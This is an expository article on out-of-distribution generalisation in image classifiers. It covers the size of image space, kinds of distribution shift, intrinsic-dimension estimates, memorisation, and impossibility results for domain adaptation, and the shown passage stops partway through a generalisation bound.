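# Out-of-distribution generalisation of image classifiers: whether training on some regions of image space transfers to others

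## Images as points in a vast space, and what transfer between regions means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as "cow" or "truck". Its makers train it on a finite collection of labelled pictures, usually from a few sources, such as photographs that people chose to put on the web or scans from one hospital. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability to correctly label kinds of pictures that were rare or absent in that collection. It matters because a classifier can score well in testing and then fail in use once the pictures change. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, traces many failed deployments to this pattern.

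Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. A third photograph, also by the water, got "mammal" but not "cow". A few chosen pictures don't show how often this happens, but the likely cause is that photographs of cows on grass are common and photographs of cows on sand are rare. Drawings of cows are even further from the common photographs, since they lack real fur and daylight.

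### Counting the possible images

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Images in CIFAR-10, a small collection for quick experiments, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a file format that stores each image as 3,072 bytes: 1,024 red values, row by row, then the green ones, then the blue. Those bytes, in order, are the coordinates of a point in a space with 3,072 axes. Image space is the set of all such points for a given image size. A region is a part of that space whose images share some property, such as all photographs of cows on grass, all pencil drawings, or everything that one camera could record.

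With 256 levels on each of 3,072 axes, there are 256 to the power 3,072 possible images, or about 10 to the power 7,398. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for photograph classifiers, a colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so there are about 10 to the power 362,507 possible images.

Against this, CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 images in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, 50,000 of them for training and 10,000 for testing.

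ImageNet is the collection behind most of the research on this subject. It began in 2009 with over 3 million labelled images, when its best-known predecessors had tens of thousands, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). By August 2014 it had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, which its makers took from WordNet, a database of English word senses. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the team sent category names and their synonyms to several image search engines, in English and in languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, then paid crowd workers to confirm that each image matched its category. A check of 1,500 test images found 5 errors. Researchers mostly use "ImageNet" to mean the subset for the yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes (120 of them breeds of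 dog), 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

Later collections drop the human check and use whatever text accompanies a picture on the web. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million image-text pairs to train CLIP, a model that learns from captions. *LAION-5B* (2022) presents an open collection of 5.85 billion pairs. The DataComp project assembled a pool of 12.8 billion, according to *DanQing* (2026). The largest of these collections is WebLI-100B, with 100 billion pairs, from *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025).

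| Set of images | Number | Exponent of ten |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, competition training set | 1,281,167 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet, whole (2014) | 14,197,122 | 7.2 |
| CLIP training pairs | 400 million | 8.6 |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 9.8 |
| DataComp pool | 12.8 billion | 10.1 |
| WebLI-100B | 100 billion | 11 |
| All possible 32 by 32 colour images | | 7,398 |
| All possible 224 by 224 colour images | | 362,507 |

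These numbers are easy to over-interpret, because almost all of the points look like television static. Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, call spaces of images "vast and sparsely populated", citing earlier work, and photographs probably vary in far fewer independent directions than they have pixels. Neighbouring points also look alike, but even cutting the 256 levels to four leaves about 10 to the power 1,850 possible small images, far more than any collection could hold.

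The share of image space that the training images cover doesn't determine whether a learned rule holds elsewhere. Twenty measurements cover almost none of a line, but a straight line fitted to them may predict other measurements very well if the underlying relation is straight. Low coverage does rule out a classifier that works by storing examples and looking up exact matches. A classifier has to label images outside its training set, and the open question is how far from the training images its labels stay accurate.

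### How a classifier learns, and how people test it

Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers (the parameters). The network turns the coordinates of an image into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Training relies on a loss, a number that grows when the correct class scores low. The training program computes the loss on a small batch of labelled images, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch. For a classifier f and n training images x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, it is looking for parameters that make the average loss

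(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

small. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. It stands in for the quantity that users care about, the expected loss over all the pictures the classifier will meet. The substitution is reasonable if the training images are independent draws from the same probability distribution as those later pictures. The distribution from which the training images and their labels come is the training distribution, p(x, y).

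Training tunes the parameters to the training images, so the loss on those images makes the classifier look better than it is. Researchers therefore hold some images back for testing. For CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky randomly picked 1,000 images of each class as the test set and left the rest for training. Because the split is random, any test image could just as well have landed in the training set, so accuracy on the test images is a fair estimate of accuracy on the whole source. With 10,000 test images, the estimate is also precise, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points for a classifier that is right 90% of the time. Similarly, the ImageNet team took the competition's training images from the existing collection, gathered more images by the same method, and randomly divided the new images into validation and test sets.

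Such a test is in-distribution by design, so it doesn't measure accuracy on images from any other source. If 99 in 100 cow photographs on the web show grass, a classifier that recognises cows only on grass loses at most one percentage point of accuracy on cows.

CLIP learns its classes differently. Radford and colleagues trained two networks together, one to turn images into lists of numbers and one to do the same for text. Each training batch held 32,768 images with their texts. Training raised the similarity between each image's list and that of its own text, and lowered it for the billion or so wrong pairings in the batch. To make a classifier, a user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a cow", runs the sentences through the text network, and assigns each image to the sentence whose list is most similar to the image's. This step uses no labelled images of cows. The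 best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

CLIP's training collection very likely contains cows on beaches and drawings of cows, because Radford and colleagues built it for breadth, from 500,000 search terms with up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each. These may therefore be familiar regions for CLIP, which makes it difficult to regard tests of this sort mainly as tests of robustness to distribution shift, as Radford and colleagues do. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI never released the training pairs; most replications use the LAION collections instead, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. "CLIP" is now also the name of a family of models, and *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluates 194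 public models of this broad type, trained on a total of 24 datasets.

### Distribution shift

The distribution q(x, y) describes the images, with their labels, that a classifier is applied to after training. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a distribution shift as any case where q differs from the training distribution p. A test set drawn from such a q is out-of-distribution, and the share of it that the classifier labels correctly is the shifted accuracy.

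The usual names for kinds of shift depend on which part of the distribution moves. In covariate shift, different images occur but any given image keeps its label: the classifier learned from photographs of cows and now meets drawings. In label shift, the classes look as they did but come in different proportions. Cows might be 5% of the training pictures and 90% of those from a dairy farm. Concept shift is a change in what a label means, as when one team of labellers counts bison as cows and the next team doesn't. (Dive into Deep Learning has the example of soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States.)

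No method can handle all of these without some assumption about how p and q relate. The textbook proves this with an example in which the images stay exactly the same but someone swaps the labels "cat" and "dog". Nothing in the images reveals the swap, so a classifier that had labelled every image correctly now gets them all wrong. Claims about transfer therefore always depend on a further assumption, usually that the link between an object's appearance and its name stays the same.

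Pictures that are rare in the training data pose a different problem from pictures that are absent from it. Suppose that beach scenes make up 1% of the training pictures and half of the pictures in use. A standard correction multiplies the loss on each training image x by q(x)/p(x), where p is the training distribution and q is the distribution in use, so that each beach picture counts fifty times and each of the others about half. This works in principle because the training set contains beach pictures to reweight. If drawings never occur in training, they lie outside the support of p, the part of image space to which it gives non-zero probability. The weight for a drawing is then infinite, and there are no training drawings to apply it to. To classify drawings, the classifier has to rely on what it learned from other kinds of picture.

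An unseen region can also lie inside the data rather than at its outer edge. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) cut compact holes out of the middle of tabular datasets and test on the removed data.

A classifier can also fail on images from regions that the training set covers. Suppose the training set shows cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, but the images the classifier later receives mostly show the reverse. It may have learned to use the ground and ignore the animal. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

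Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned this distinction into two quantities. They start from features, properties of an image such as shape, colour or background, and set aside those that determine the label. The remaining features fall into a set S, whose members occur under only one of the two distributions, and a set T, whose members occur under both. With z for a feature value, the definitions are

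D_div = ½ ∫ over S of |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫ over T of √(p(z) q(z)) · Σ over y of |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Diversity shift measures how much of the probability lies on features that occur in only one of the two distributions. Correlation shift measures how much the relationship between shared features and labels differs between them. It weights each feature by the square root of the product of its densities in the two distributions, so features that are very rare in one of them count for little. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

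In the cow example, if all the training images are photographs, all the test images are drawings, and style is the only feature, the two sets have no style in common, so D_div is ½(1 + 1) = 1. If the feature is instead the ground, and both sets are half grass and half sand, D_div is 0. Suppose that in training 90% of the animals on grass and 10% of those on sand are cows, the rest are camels, and in testing these percentages are swapped. For each kind of ground, the probabilities of cow and camel then each differ by 0.8 between training and testing, so D_cor is ½(0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8.

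The features of real photographs are not known in advance, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training images from test images and estimated the two integrals from the features it learned. Datasets in which the picture style or camera location changes showed mostly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, where the colours of handwritten digits correlate with the labels in training and the correlation reverses in testing, showed mostly correlation shift. The estimates depend on which features the network learns and on the threshold for treating a feature as absent, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas would also work. The distinction still matters in practice, because most of the specialised training methods they tested beat ordinary training on at most one of the two groups of datasets.

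### The question, stated precisely

"Does the classifier generalise?" is too loose to answer. A usable version names a region, a measure and a standard of comparison.

Cows on beaches, drawings of cows, and cows photographed at night by a camera fixed to a tree lie in different regions of image space. A classifier's success in one region is weak evidence that it will succeed in the others.

The measure is mostly shifted accuracy, but even then the arithmetic can mislead. In their main experiment Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and tested it on other days at the same places and at nine new places in the same part of the American Southwest. Errors rose from 19.06% to 41.04%. When they cropped each picture to the animal, errors rose from 8.14% to 19.56%. So cropping shrank the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, and at the same time raised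 the ratio of errors from 2.2 to 2.4. Whether cropping helped transfer depends on which of those one reports. (It clearly helped accuracy, in both places.)

Whether a classifier transfers well depends on what its accuracy is compared with. Suppose it has ten equally common classes and gets 60% of drawings right. That is poor compared with its 95% on photographs, but good compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Its accuracy can also be compared with that of other classifiers that do equally well on photographs, or with that of people. The comparison with people guards against the common mistake of blaming the classifier when the test set is full of animals too blurred or hidden for anyone to recognise.

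No single kind of evidence covers the whole question. Measurements of natural images can show how they are spread through image space, and so how far a new picture typically lies from the training images, but they do not test a classifier. Mathematical results give conditions under which transfer must succeed or can fail, but they do not establish whether real photographs meet those conditions. Freshly collected photographs show how much accuracy drops under a mild, realistic shift, but usually not why. Controlled experiments change one thing, such as the background or the pose, and can identify a cause, although the resulting pictures may resemble nothing in ordinary use. Experiments on training data and training methods test what improves transfer. Records from hospitals, wildlife cameras and similar places contain the shifts that people actually face, but the equipment, the population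 and the labels tend to change all at once.

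## Measurements of how natural images are distributed

Natural images occupy only a very small part of image space. The usual description of this part is the manifold hypothesis, which is that natural images lie on or near a surface, called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions than image space. If a camera pointed at a cow moves a little to the left, thousands of pixel values change together, and the resulting images trace a curve through image space. Raising the camera, dimming the light or turning the cow's head gives other curves. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which images can vary along the surface.

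Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, cite two observations that support the manifold hypothesis. Slightly changing a photograph's brightness or contrast produces another plausible photograph, and randomly chosen pixels hardly ever form a picture. These observations suggest that natural images are concentrated in a few regions of image space, but they don't show that the images form one smooth surface or how many dimensions it would have.

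According to an older result in learning theory, the number of examples a learner needs to find the boundary between two classes grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data, not with the number of pixels. A low intrinsic dimension would therefore help to explain how classifiers can learn from so few images.

### Estimating dimension from neighbours

On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle brings in about four times as many points. In 26 dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball brings in 67 million times as many. So when the dimension is high, a point's nearest few neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance from it. In 2004 the statisticians Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned this into an estimator. For an image x and its k nearest neighbours it is

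d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ over j = 1, …, k − 1 of ln(Tₖ(x)/Tⱼ(x)) ]⁻¹,

where Tⱼ(x) is the straight-line distance in pixel space from x to its j-th nearest neighbour.

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of an image lie at distances 1.00, 1.02 and 1.05. The two logarithms are ln(1.05/1.00) = 0.0488 and ln(1.05/1.02) = 0.0290. Their average is 0.0389, and its inverse is about 26. If the distances were 1.00, 1.50 and 2.00, the same steps would give about 2.

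An estimate from a single image and three neighbours is very noisy, so Pope and colleagues average the quantity in square brackets over many images before inverting it. The method assumes that the images are drawn independently and spread evenly within each small neighbourhood.

Since nobody knows the true dimension of photographs, the estimator was first tested on artificial images. BigGAN, a network trained on ImageNet, turns 128 random numbers into an image. With 10 of these numbers varying and the rest set to zero, the images could vary in at most 10 independent directions. The estimates settled near 10 for images of basenjis, a breed of dog. They were lower for images of coffee, perhaps because the generator did not use all 10 numbers independently.

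Applied to real datasets, the estimator gave these values:

| Dataset | Content | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 7 to 13 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 9 to 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small pictures, 100 classes | 11 to 23 |
| CelebA | Faces | 9 to 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures, 10 classes | 13 to 26 |
| MS-COCO | Everyday scenes | 22 to 37 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 26 to 43 |

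The low end of each range comes from using three neighbours and the high end from using ten or twenty. The order of the datasets hardly depends on that choice, although CelebA comes below CIFAR-100 with three neighbours and above it with twenty. Even the highest figure for ImageNet is far smaller than the number of coordinates in each image, which is 150,528.

Pope and colleagues tested the prediction about sample sizes by generating pictures of basenjis and beagles at 32 by 32 pixels, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers, and training a standard network to tell the breeds apart. With more free numbers, the network needed more training pictures to reach the same error on 1,700 test pictures. Keeping all 128 numbers free and resizing the pictures to between 16 and 256 pixels a side made little or no difference to how many it needed. Their method of enlarging pictures copies pixels, so it adds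 coordinates without the extra detail that a sharper camera would also capture. Results on real datasets mostly followed the order of the estimated dimensions, though the order sometimes changed when there were few training pictures.

All of these tests were in-distribution, so they are evidence about how many images a classifier needs from a region to do well there, not about transfer to other regions.

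### How far to trust the estimates

The generated pictures also show where the estimator stops working. With 10,000 basenjis and twenty neighbours, it estimated a dimension of 11.8 for pictures generated from 8 free numbers, 19.0 for 16, 27.9 for 32, 31.9 for 64 and 31.3 for 128. Above about 30, the estimate may not rise even when the true dimension is much higher. ImageNet's estimate of 43 is uncomfortably close to this range, although ImageNet has far more pictures. In another test, Pope and colleagues added random noise in 2,560 independent directions to CIFAR-10, so that the true dimension was at least 2,560. The estimates were only between 136 and 197, which they attributed to having too few samples.

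Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, also found that neighbour-based estimates are too low on artificial surfaces of known dimension, and that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Researchers usually respond by treating the estimates as lower bounds and relying on comparisons between them. Schulte and Rügamer doubt the comparisons too, because they prove that the layers of nearly all networks cannot raise the dimension of the data passing through them, yet the estimates typically rise over the early layers. Something other than dimension must be causing that rise. Their result concerns data inside a network, not raw pictures, and in the tests with free numbers and added noise, the estimates did rise with the true dimension until they levelled off.

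Other methods give very different estimates from this one. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Suppose an image lies on a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ blurs the whole distribution. The noise spreads probability into the D − d directions that leave the surface, so for small σ the logarithm of the blurred density at the image is roughly (d − D) · ln σ plus a constant. The slope of this logarithm against ln σ is therefore about d − D, which gives d because D is known. The table compares this method with those that Pope and colleagues tried.

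| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Levina-Bickel, five neighbours | 11 | 21 |
| GeoMLE, which corrects for uneven density and curvature | 25 | 96 |
| TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours | 15 | 11 |
| Distances along a network of neighbours | 7 | 7 |
| Diffusion model, Kamkari and colleagues | about 130 | |

On artificial surfaces, the diffusion estimate was fairly accurate even at high dimension, with an average error of 12.8 for a surface of 900 dimensions in a space of 1,000. On photographs, the estimate depended strongly on the network's architecture, and the automatic choice of σ failed with the architecture that works best for pictures. Kamkari and colleagues therefore trust the method more for ranking images by complexity than for estimating their dimension. Its rankings agree well with the sizes of the compressed image files.

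The intrinsic dimension of ImageNet is probably well below the number of pixels per image, but the estimate of 26 to 43 is better read as a lower bound.

### How much of the surface the training images cover

Even a lower bound on the intrinsic dimension is enough for a rough calculation of coverage. Suppose the surface is a box with one axis per intrinsic dimension, and each axis is divided in two. With 26 dimensions, the box has 2^26 cells, or about 67 million. With 43, it has about 8.8 trillion.

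The 1.28 million training images of the ImageNet competition could occupy at most 1.9% of the 67 million cells. CLIP's 400 million pairs would supply an average of six images per cell, and WebLI-100B about 1,500. With 43 dimensions, the competition set could occupy at most one cell in 6.9 million, and WebLI-100B at most about 1.1% of the cells. If the true dimension is 100, halving every axis gives more than 10^30 cells, and any existing collection could occupy only a negligible fraction of them.

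Halving each axis is also very coarse. If images are spread evenly through the box, two in the same cell are still on average half as far apart as two drawn at random. Cutting each axis into ten reduces that to a tenth but raises the number of cells to 10^26 or 10^43. A hundred billion images would then occupy at most one cell in 10^15, or one in 10^32.

The calculation assumes that all cells are equally likely, but real photographs are concentrated in some cells and nearly absent from others, so a new photograph is more likely to fall near an old one than the cell counts suggest. It applies ImageNet's dimension to web collections, which are probably more varied. It also treats every direction as equally important, although a classifier that detects cows can ignore most changes in the sky. The calculation matters only for a learner that needs an example in every cell, and learning a rule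 that holds across cells takes far fewer examples.

The calculation shows that web-scale collections have not finely sampled the space of natural photographs. In so many dimensions, even a new image from the same source usually falls outside the convex hull of the training images (the smallest convex set that contains them all).

### Evidence against a single smooth surface

The box in this calculation has the same number of dimensions everywhere. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, propose instead that images lie on several separate surfaces, each with its own number of dimensions. For example, one can gradually reshape any handwritten 2 into any other 2 by passing only through 2s, but reshaping a 2 into an 8 would probably produce some shapes that are neither.

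To test for gaps, Brown and colleagues used a limitation of common image generators, which are continuous functions that turn random numbers into images. In practice the random numbers come from one connected set, so the images also form a connected set, and some of them must fall in any gap. They therefore compared one generator for a whole dataset with a separate generator for each class, using the same total amount of computation. Separate generators improved the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the data at random instead made the score worse on both datasets, so the gain didn't come from having more parameters.

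The other results are less clear. On CIFAR-100 the separate generators did much worse (209.9 against 145.0), which Brown and colleagues attribute to having only 500 images per class. On SVHN the random split beat the split by class with one type of generator, but not with another. The experiment also can't rule out that one class is easier for a generator to learn than ten, even if the classes touch.

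They also applied the Levina-Bickel estimator to each class separately. In every dataset except SVHN, the dimension estimates differed more between classes than between random samples of one class. CIFAR-100 classes with higher estimates were somewhat harder to classify, with correlations between dimension and accuracy of about −0.24 to −0.27. Giving those classes more weight in training raised accuracy only from 61.38% to 61.77%, so whatever the estimates measure explains only a small part of the difficulty.

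Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that the dimension varies even within a connected piece. Their simplest example is a set of drawings of a rectangle and a disc. One number sets the rectangle's size and position, and another sets the disc's, so the drawings generally vary in two directions. When the disc hides the rectangle, changing the rectangle doesn't change the drawing, so the drawings vary in only one direction. About 27% of the drawings lay along such one-dimensional curves.

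Some photographs can vary in more ways than others. A beard adds ways for a portrait to vary, while a distant school bus that appears as a few yellow pixels can vary in very few. Wang and Wang picture the set of natural images as surfaces of different dimensions that meet along their edges, a structure called a CW complex.

Their test for real images starts from m(x), the inverse of the estimated dimension at image x, and measures how much it varies across a dataset:

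Iₖ = (k − 1) · Var(m) / (mean of m)².

On a smooth surface with smoothly varying density, Iₖ should be close to 1. With 100 neighbours, it was close to 1 for points on artificial ellipsoids, 17.25 for the rectangles and discs, and well above 1 for every class tested in MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a set of clothing pictures. The ellipsoid samples were as large as the classes, so small samples alone don't explain the difference. But 100 neighbours are a fifth of a CIFAR-100 class, so the neighbourhood is not small, and sharp changes in density across it might also raise Iₖ.

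### Estimating the probability of an image

A more direct approach is to estimate each image's probability. A network can easily learn to score some images higher than others, but the scores are probabilities only if they are normalised to add up to one over all of image space, and nobody can compute that sum directly.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, found a way around it. Their network takes a noisy image y and the variance t of its noise, and returns a single number U(y, t), the energy, which should equal −log p(y) at that noise level. For a clean image x with d pixels and y = x + noise, the true energy satisfies two equations:

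∇U(y, t) = E[ (y − x)/t | y ]

∂U/∂t = E[ d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²) | y ].

According to the first equation, the slope of the energy at a noisy image gives the direction of the average noise in it. A network can therefore learn the slope by learning to remove noise, as diffusion models do. Slopes alone don't reliably give the difference in energy between two very different photographs, because any path between them crosses a part of image space with no training images. The second equation describes how the energy changes as noise increases, so the two photographs can be compared through very noisy versions of them, which no longer have an empty region between them.

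At very high noise, the distribution is almost exactly a Gaussian, so the missing constant can be calculated from the Gaussian's known formula. Adding noise redistributes probability without changing the total, so the same constant holds for clean images. The normalisation is approximate, and Guth and colleagues have no proof that low training error guarantees accurate probabilities, but their model scores about as well on held-out images as the best earlier models. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to noise correlated between pixels, for uses such as deblurring.

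For greyscale ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, the average energy implies about 10 to the power 5,180 natural images, a tiny fraction of the 10 to the power 9,860 possible ones. A surface of 43 dimensions could hold that many only if each direction had about 10 to the power 120 distinguishable steps. Much of the variety must therefore lie in other directions, presumably in fine texture and noise that neighbour-based estimates miss.

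The probabilities of individual images differed by a factor of up to about 10^14,000. Small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest probabilities, and images full of dense texture had the lowest. A kind of image with high individual probabilities isn't necessarily common, because there are vastly more possible textured images than plain ones, which nearly offsets the lower probability of each. A featureless grey square had a higher probability than all of the example photographs, so a high-probability image doesn't necessarily resemble the training set.

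Guth and colleagues also measured local dimension, by adding noise of variance t to an image, removing it with the best available denoiser, and dividing the remaining squared error by t. If the image lies on a flat k-dimensional sheet, the denoiser can remove the noise that points away from the sheet but not the noise along it, which leaves a squared error of about k · t. Over a wide range of noise levels, the estimated dimension varied between photographs from near zero to nearly the full 4,096. Textured images had higher dimensions than plain ones. These results are consistent with Wang and Wang's claim that no single dimension describes natural images.

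The learned model fits less well with the separate pieces described by Brown and colleagues. In the model, a photograph becomes steadily more probable as its contrast falls, until it is plain grey, so any two photographs are connected through a grey square. But the model can't show whether the pieces are truly separate, because it is designed to give every point in image space some probability, which rules out true gaps.

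Another of their experiments bears more directly on transfer. They divided the training images into two halves, trained a separate network on N images from each, and compared the probabilities that the two networks gave to all 2N images. For small N, the probabilities were very different. At N = 100,000, they were almost the same for each image, although the networks had no training images in common. Each network's estimates must therefore reflect something beyond its own training images. However, the networks have the same design, so they could share the same errors. Both halves also came from ImageNet, so the experiment tests transfer only to new images from the same source.

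Still, 100,000 images is very few compared with the cell counts above. Guth and colleagues point out that the local dimensions they measured are too high for low dimension alone to explain learning from so few images. They conclude that the distribution of images must have some further regularity, which nobody has yet described exactly.

### Rare appearances within a class

Regularity of this kind may help little with pictures that are unusual for their class. Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014), in *Capturing Long-Tail Distributions of Object Subcategories*, examined buses and people in PASCAL, an older collection of annotated photographs. Annotators had marked a fixed set of points on each object, and the points visible in a photograph roughly indicate the viewpoint and what is blocking the view. A few patterns of visible points were very common and a great many occurred only a few times,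 which makes the distribution long-tailed. Appearances in the tail lie within the support of the training distribution, but a training set may contain only one example of each, or none.

Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner has to memorise rare cases to reach the best possible accuracy. Memorising here means labelling a training image correctly only because that image was in the training set. His model divides each class into many subpopulations, and examples of one reveal little about the others. When a subpopulation appears exactly once among n training images, the learner can't tell whether it is an outlier that will never recur or one of many rare kinds that each make up about 1/n of all images. If the distribution has a long tail, many of these single examples belong to such rare kinds, and ignoring all the single examples lowers accuracy substantially.

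Suppose a class has 400 rare appearances, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so that together they account for 40% of its photographs. In a training set of 1,000 photographs of the class, about 147 of these appearances will turn up exactly once, and about 147 won't turn up at all. A learner that treats the single examples as noise may misclassify the 14.7% of future photographs that show those appearances. Another 14.7% will show appearances missing from the training set, and the learner's accuracy on these depends entirely on transfer from other appearances.

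Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorisation on real datasets. Their memorisation score for a training image is the probability that a network labels it correctly after training with it, minus the same probability after training without it. The influence of a training image on a test image is the corresponding difference in the probability that the test image is labelled correctly. Retraining for every image would take too long, so they trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data and compared those trained with a given image to those trained without it.

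Many images in ImageNet and CIFAR-100 had high memorisation scores, and removing them from the training set lowered test accuracy. For some test images, correct classification depended mostly on a single memorised training image, and the two usually looked very much alike. Memorised images thus seem to help mainly with images that closely resemble them, so the benefit probably fades quickly as similarity decreases.

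## What mathematics says about predicting outside the sampled regions

When a picture does not closely resemble any training image, a classifier can label it correctly only if the rule it learned from the training images also holds for that picture. The mathematical results concern when this can be guaranteed.

### Two rules that no learner can tell apart

Suppose all the training images are photographs of cows and camels, and the classifier later has to label drawings of them. Rule g labels every picture by the animal in it. Rule g′ gives photographs the same labels as g but gives drawings the opposite ones. Every labelled photograph fits both rules equally well, so no number of photographs favours either. Unlabelled drawings don't help, because the drawings themselves are the same under both rules. Whatever the classifier answers for a drawing is right under one rule and wrong under the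 other, so

(error on drawings under g) + (error on drawings under g′) = 1.

So the classifier gets half or more of the drawings wrong under at least one of the rules. If it does well under g, something in its design or training must have favoured g over g′.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) built their proofs in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* on pairs of rules like these. No image has to change its label, unlike in the earlier swap of "cat" and "dog". Each rule gives each image one fixed label, so the shift is a pure covariate shift, which is usually considered the benign kind.

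Rule g′ looks absurd to anyone familiar with drawings. A more realistic rival to g is a rule that labels pictures by the ground, which also fits the training set perfectly if every cow in it stands on grass and every camel on sand.

The rules don't even have to agree exactly. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, consider two functions whose typical difference over the training range is ε, and n training examples with random noise of standard deviation σ. For any method of deciding which function produced the data, the chance of a correct decision, in the worse of the two cases, is at most

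Φ(√n · ε / (2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, this is Φ(0.5), or 69%. With ε = 0.001 it is 52%, barely better than a coin toss.

Their main illustration is the function sin(x). Between −π and π, a certain polynomial of degree 9 stays within 0.01 of it. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on the sine between −π and π, once with x as its input and once with the pair (sin x, cos x). Both versions had an error of 0.3% inside the training range. Between π and 3π, the errors were 155.9% and 0.3%. Supplying sin x as an input practically gives away the answer, so this doesn't show that networks can find such inputs themselves. It does show how little the error inside the range reveals about the error outside it. (The formula sets no limit in this example, because the data had no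 noise. The network had enough information to rule out the polynomial and still didn't learn to repeat the wave.)

The older no-free-lunch theorems cover every conceivable rule, so they no longer apply if we assume the true rule is smooth. That assumption isn't enough here, because the sine and the polynomial are both smooth.

### Reweighting, and where it stops

Reweighting, the correction that multiplies the loss on each training image by q(x)/p(x), rests on a simple identity. With ℓ(x) for the classifier's loss on image x, the expected loss in use is

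Σ q(x) · ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, so we can estimate it from the training images, provided that each image has the same label in training and in use and that p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. If 30% of the images in use are drawings and all the training images are photographs, the ratio is undefined for the drawings, and the weighted average covers only the other 70%, whatever the weights.

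Reweighting becomes unreliable well before p reaches zero. In the earlier example, beach scenes were 1% of the training pictures and half of the pictures in use, so each had a weight of about 50. The usual formula for effective sample size divides the number of examples by the average squared weight, which makes 10,000 training pictures equivalent to about 400 from the distribution in use. If beaches were 0.01% of the training pictures, the equivalent would be about 4. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes missing coverage as typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning, which makes reweighting inapplicable to many of them.

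Reweighting can do harm even where the weights exist. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give an example in which each input is a number between 0 and 1, and every classifier labels inputs below some threshold "cow" and those above it "camel". The training inputs are spread evenly. Those between 0.85 and 0.95 are camels and the rest are cows, so the best threshold is 0.85, which gets only the top 5% of inputs wrong. In use, however, every input lies between 0.95 and 1. If these inputs are cows, as in training, the ordinary classifier gets all of them wrong, while reweighting moves the threshold to 1 and gets all of them right. If they are camels, the results are reversed. The training examples and the unlabelled inputs are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them whether to reweight.

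The camel case seems to break the rule that inputs keep their labels. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues avoid this by alternating training and test inputs along the line, so that no input occurs in both sets and none changes its label.

### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known positive result. Let H be the family of classifiers that a learner can choose from, with two classes. For every classifier h in H,

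error in use(h) ≤ training-distribution error(h) + ½ d(p, q) + λ.

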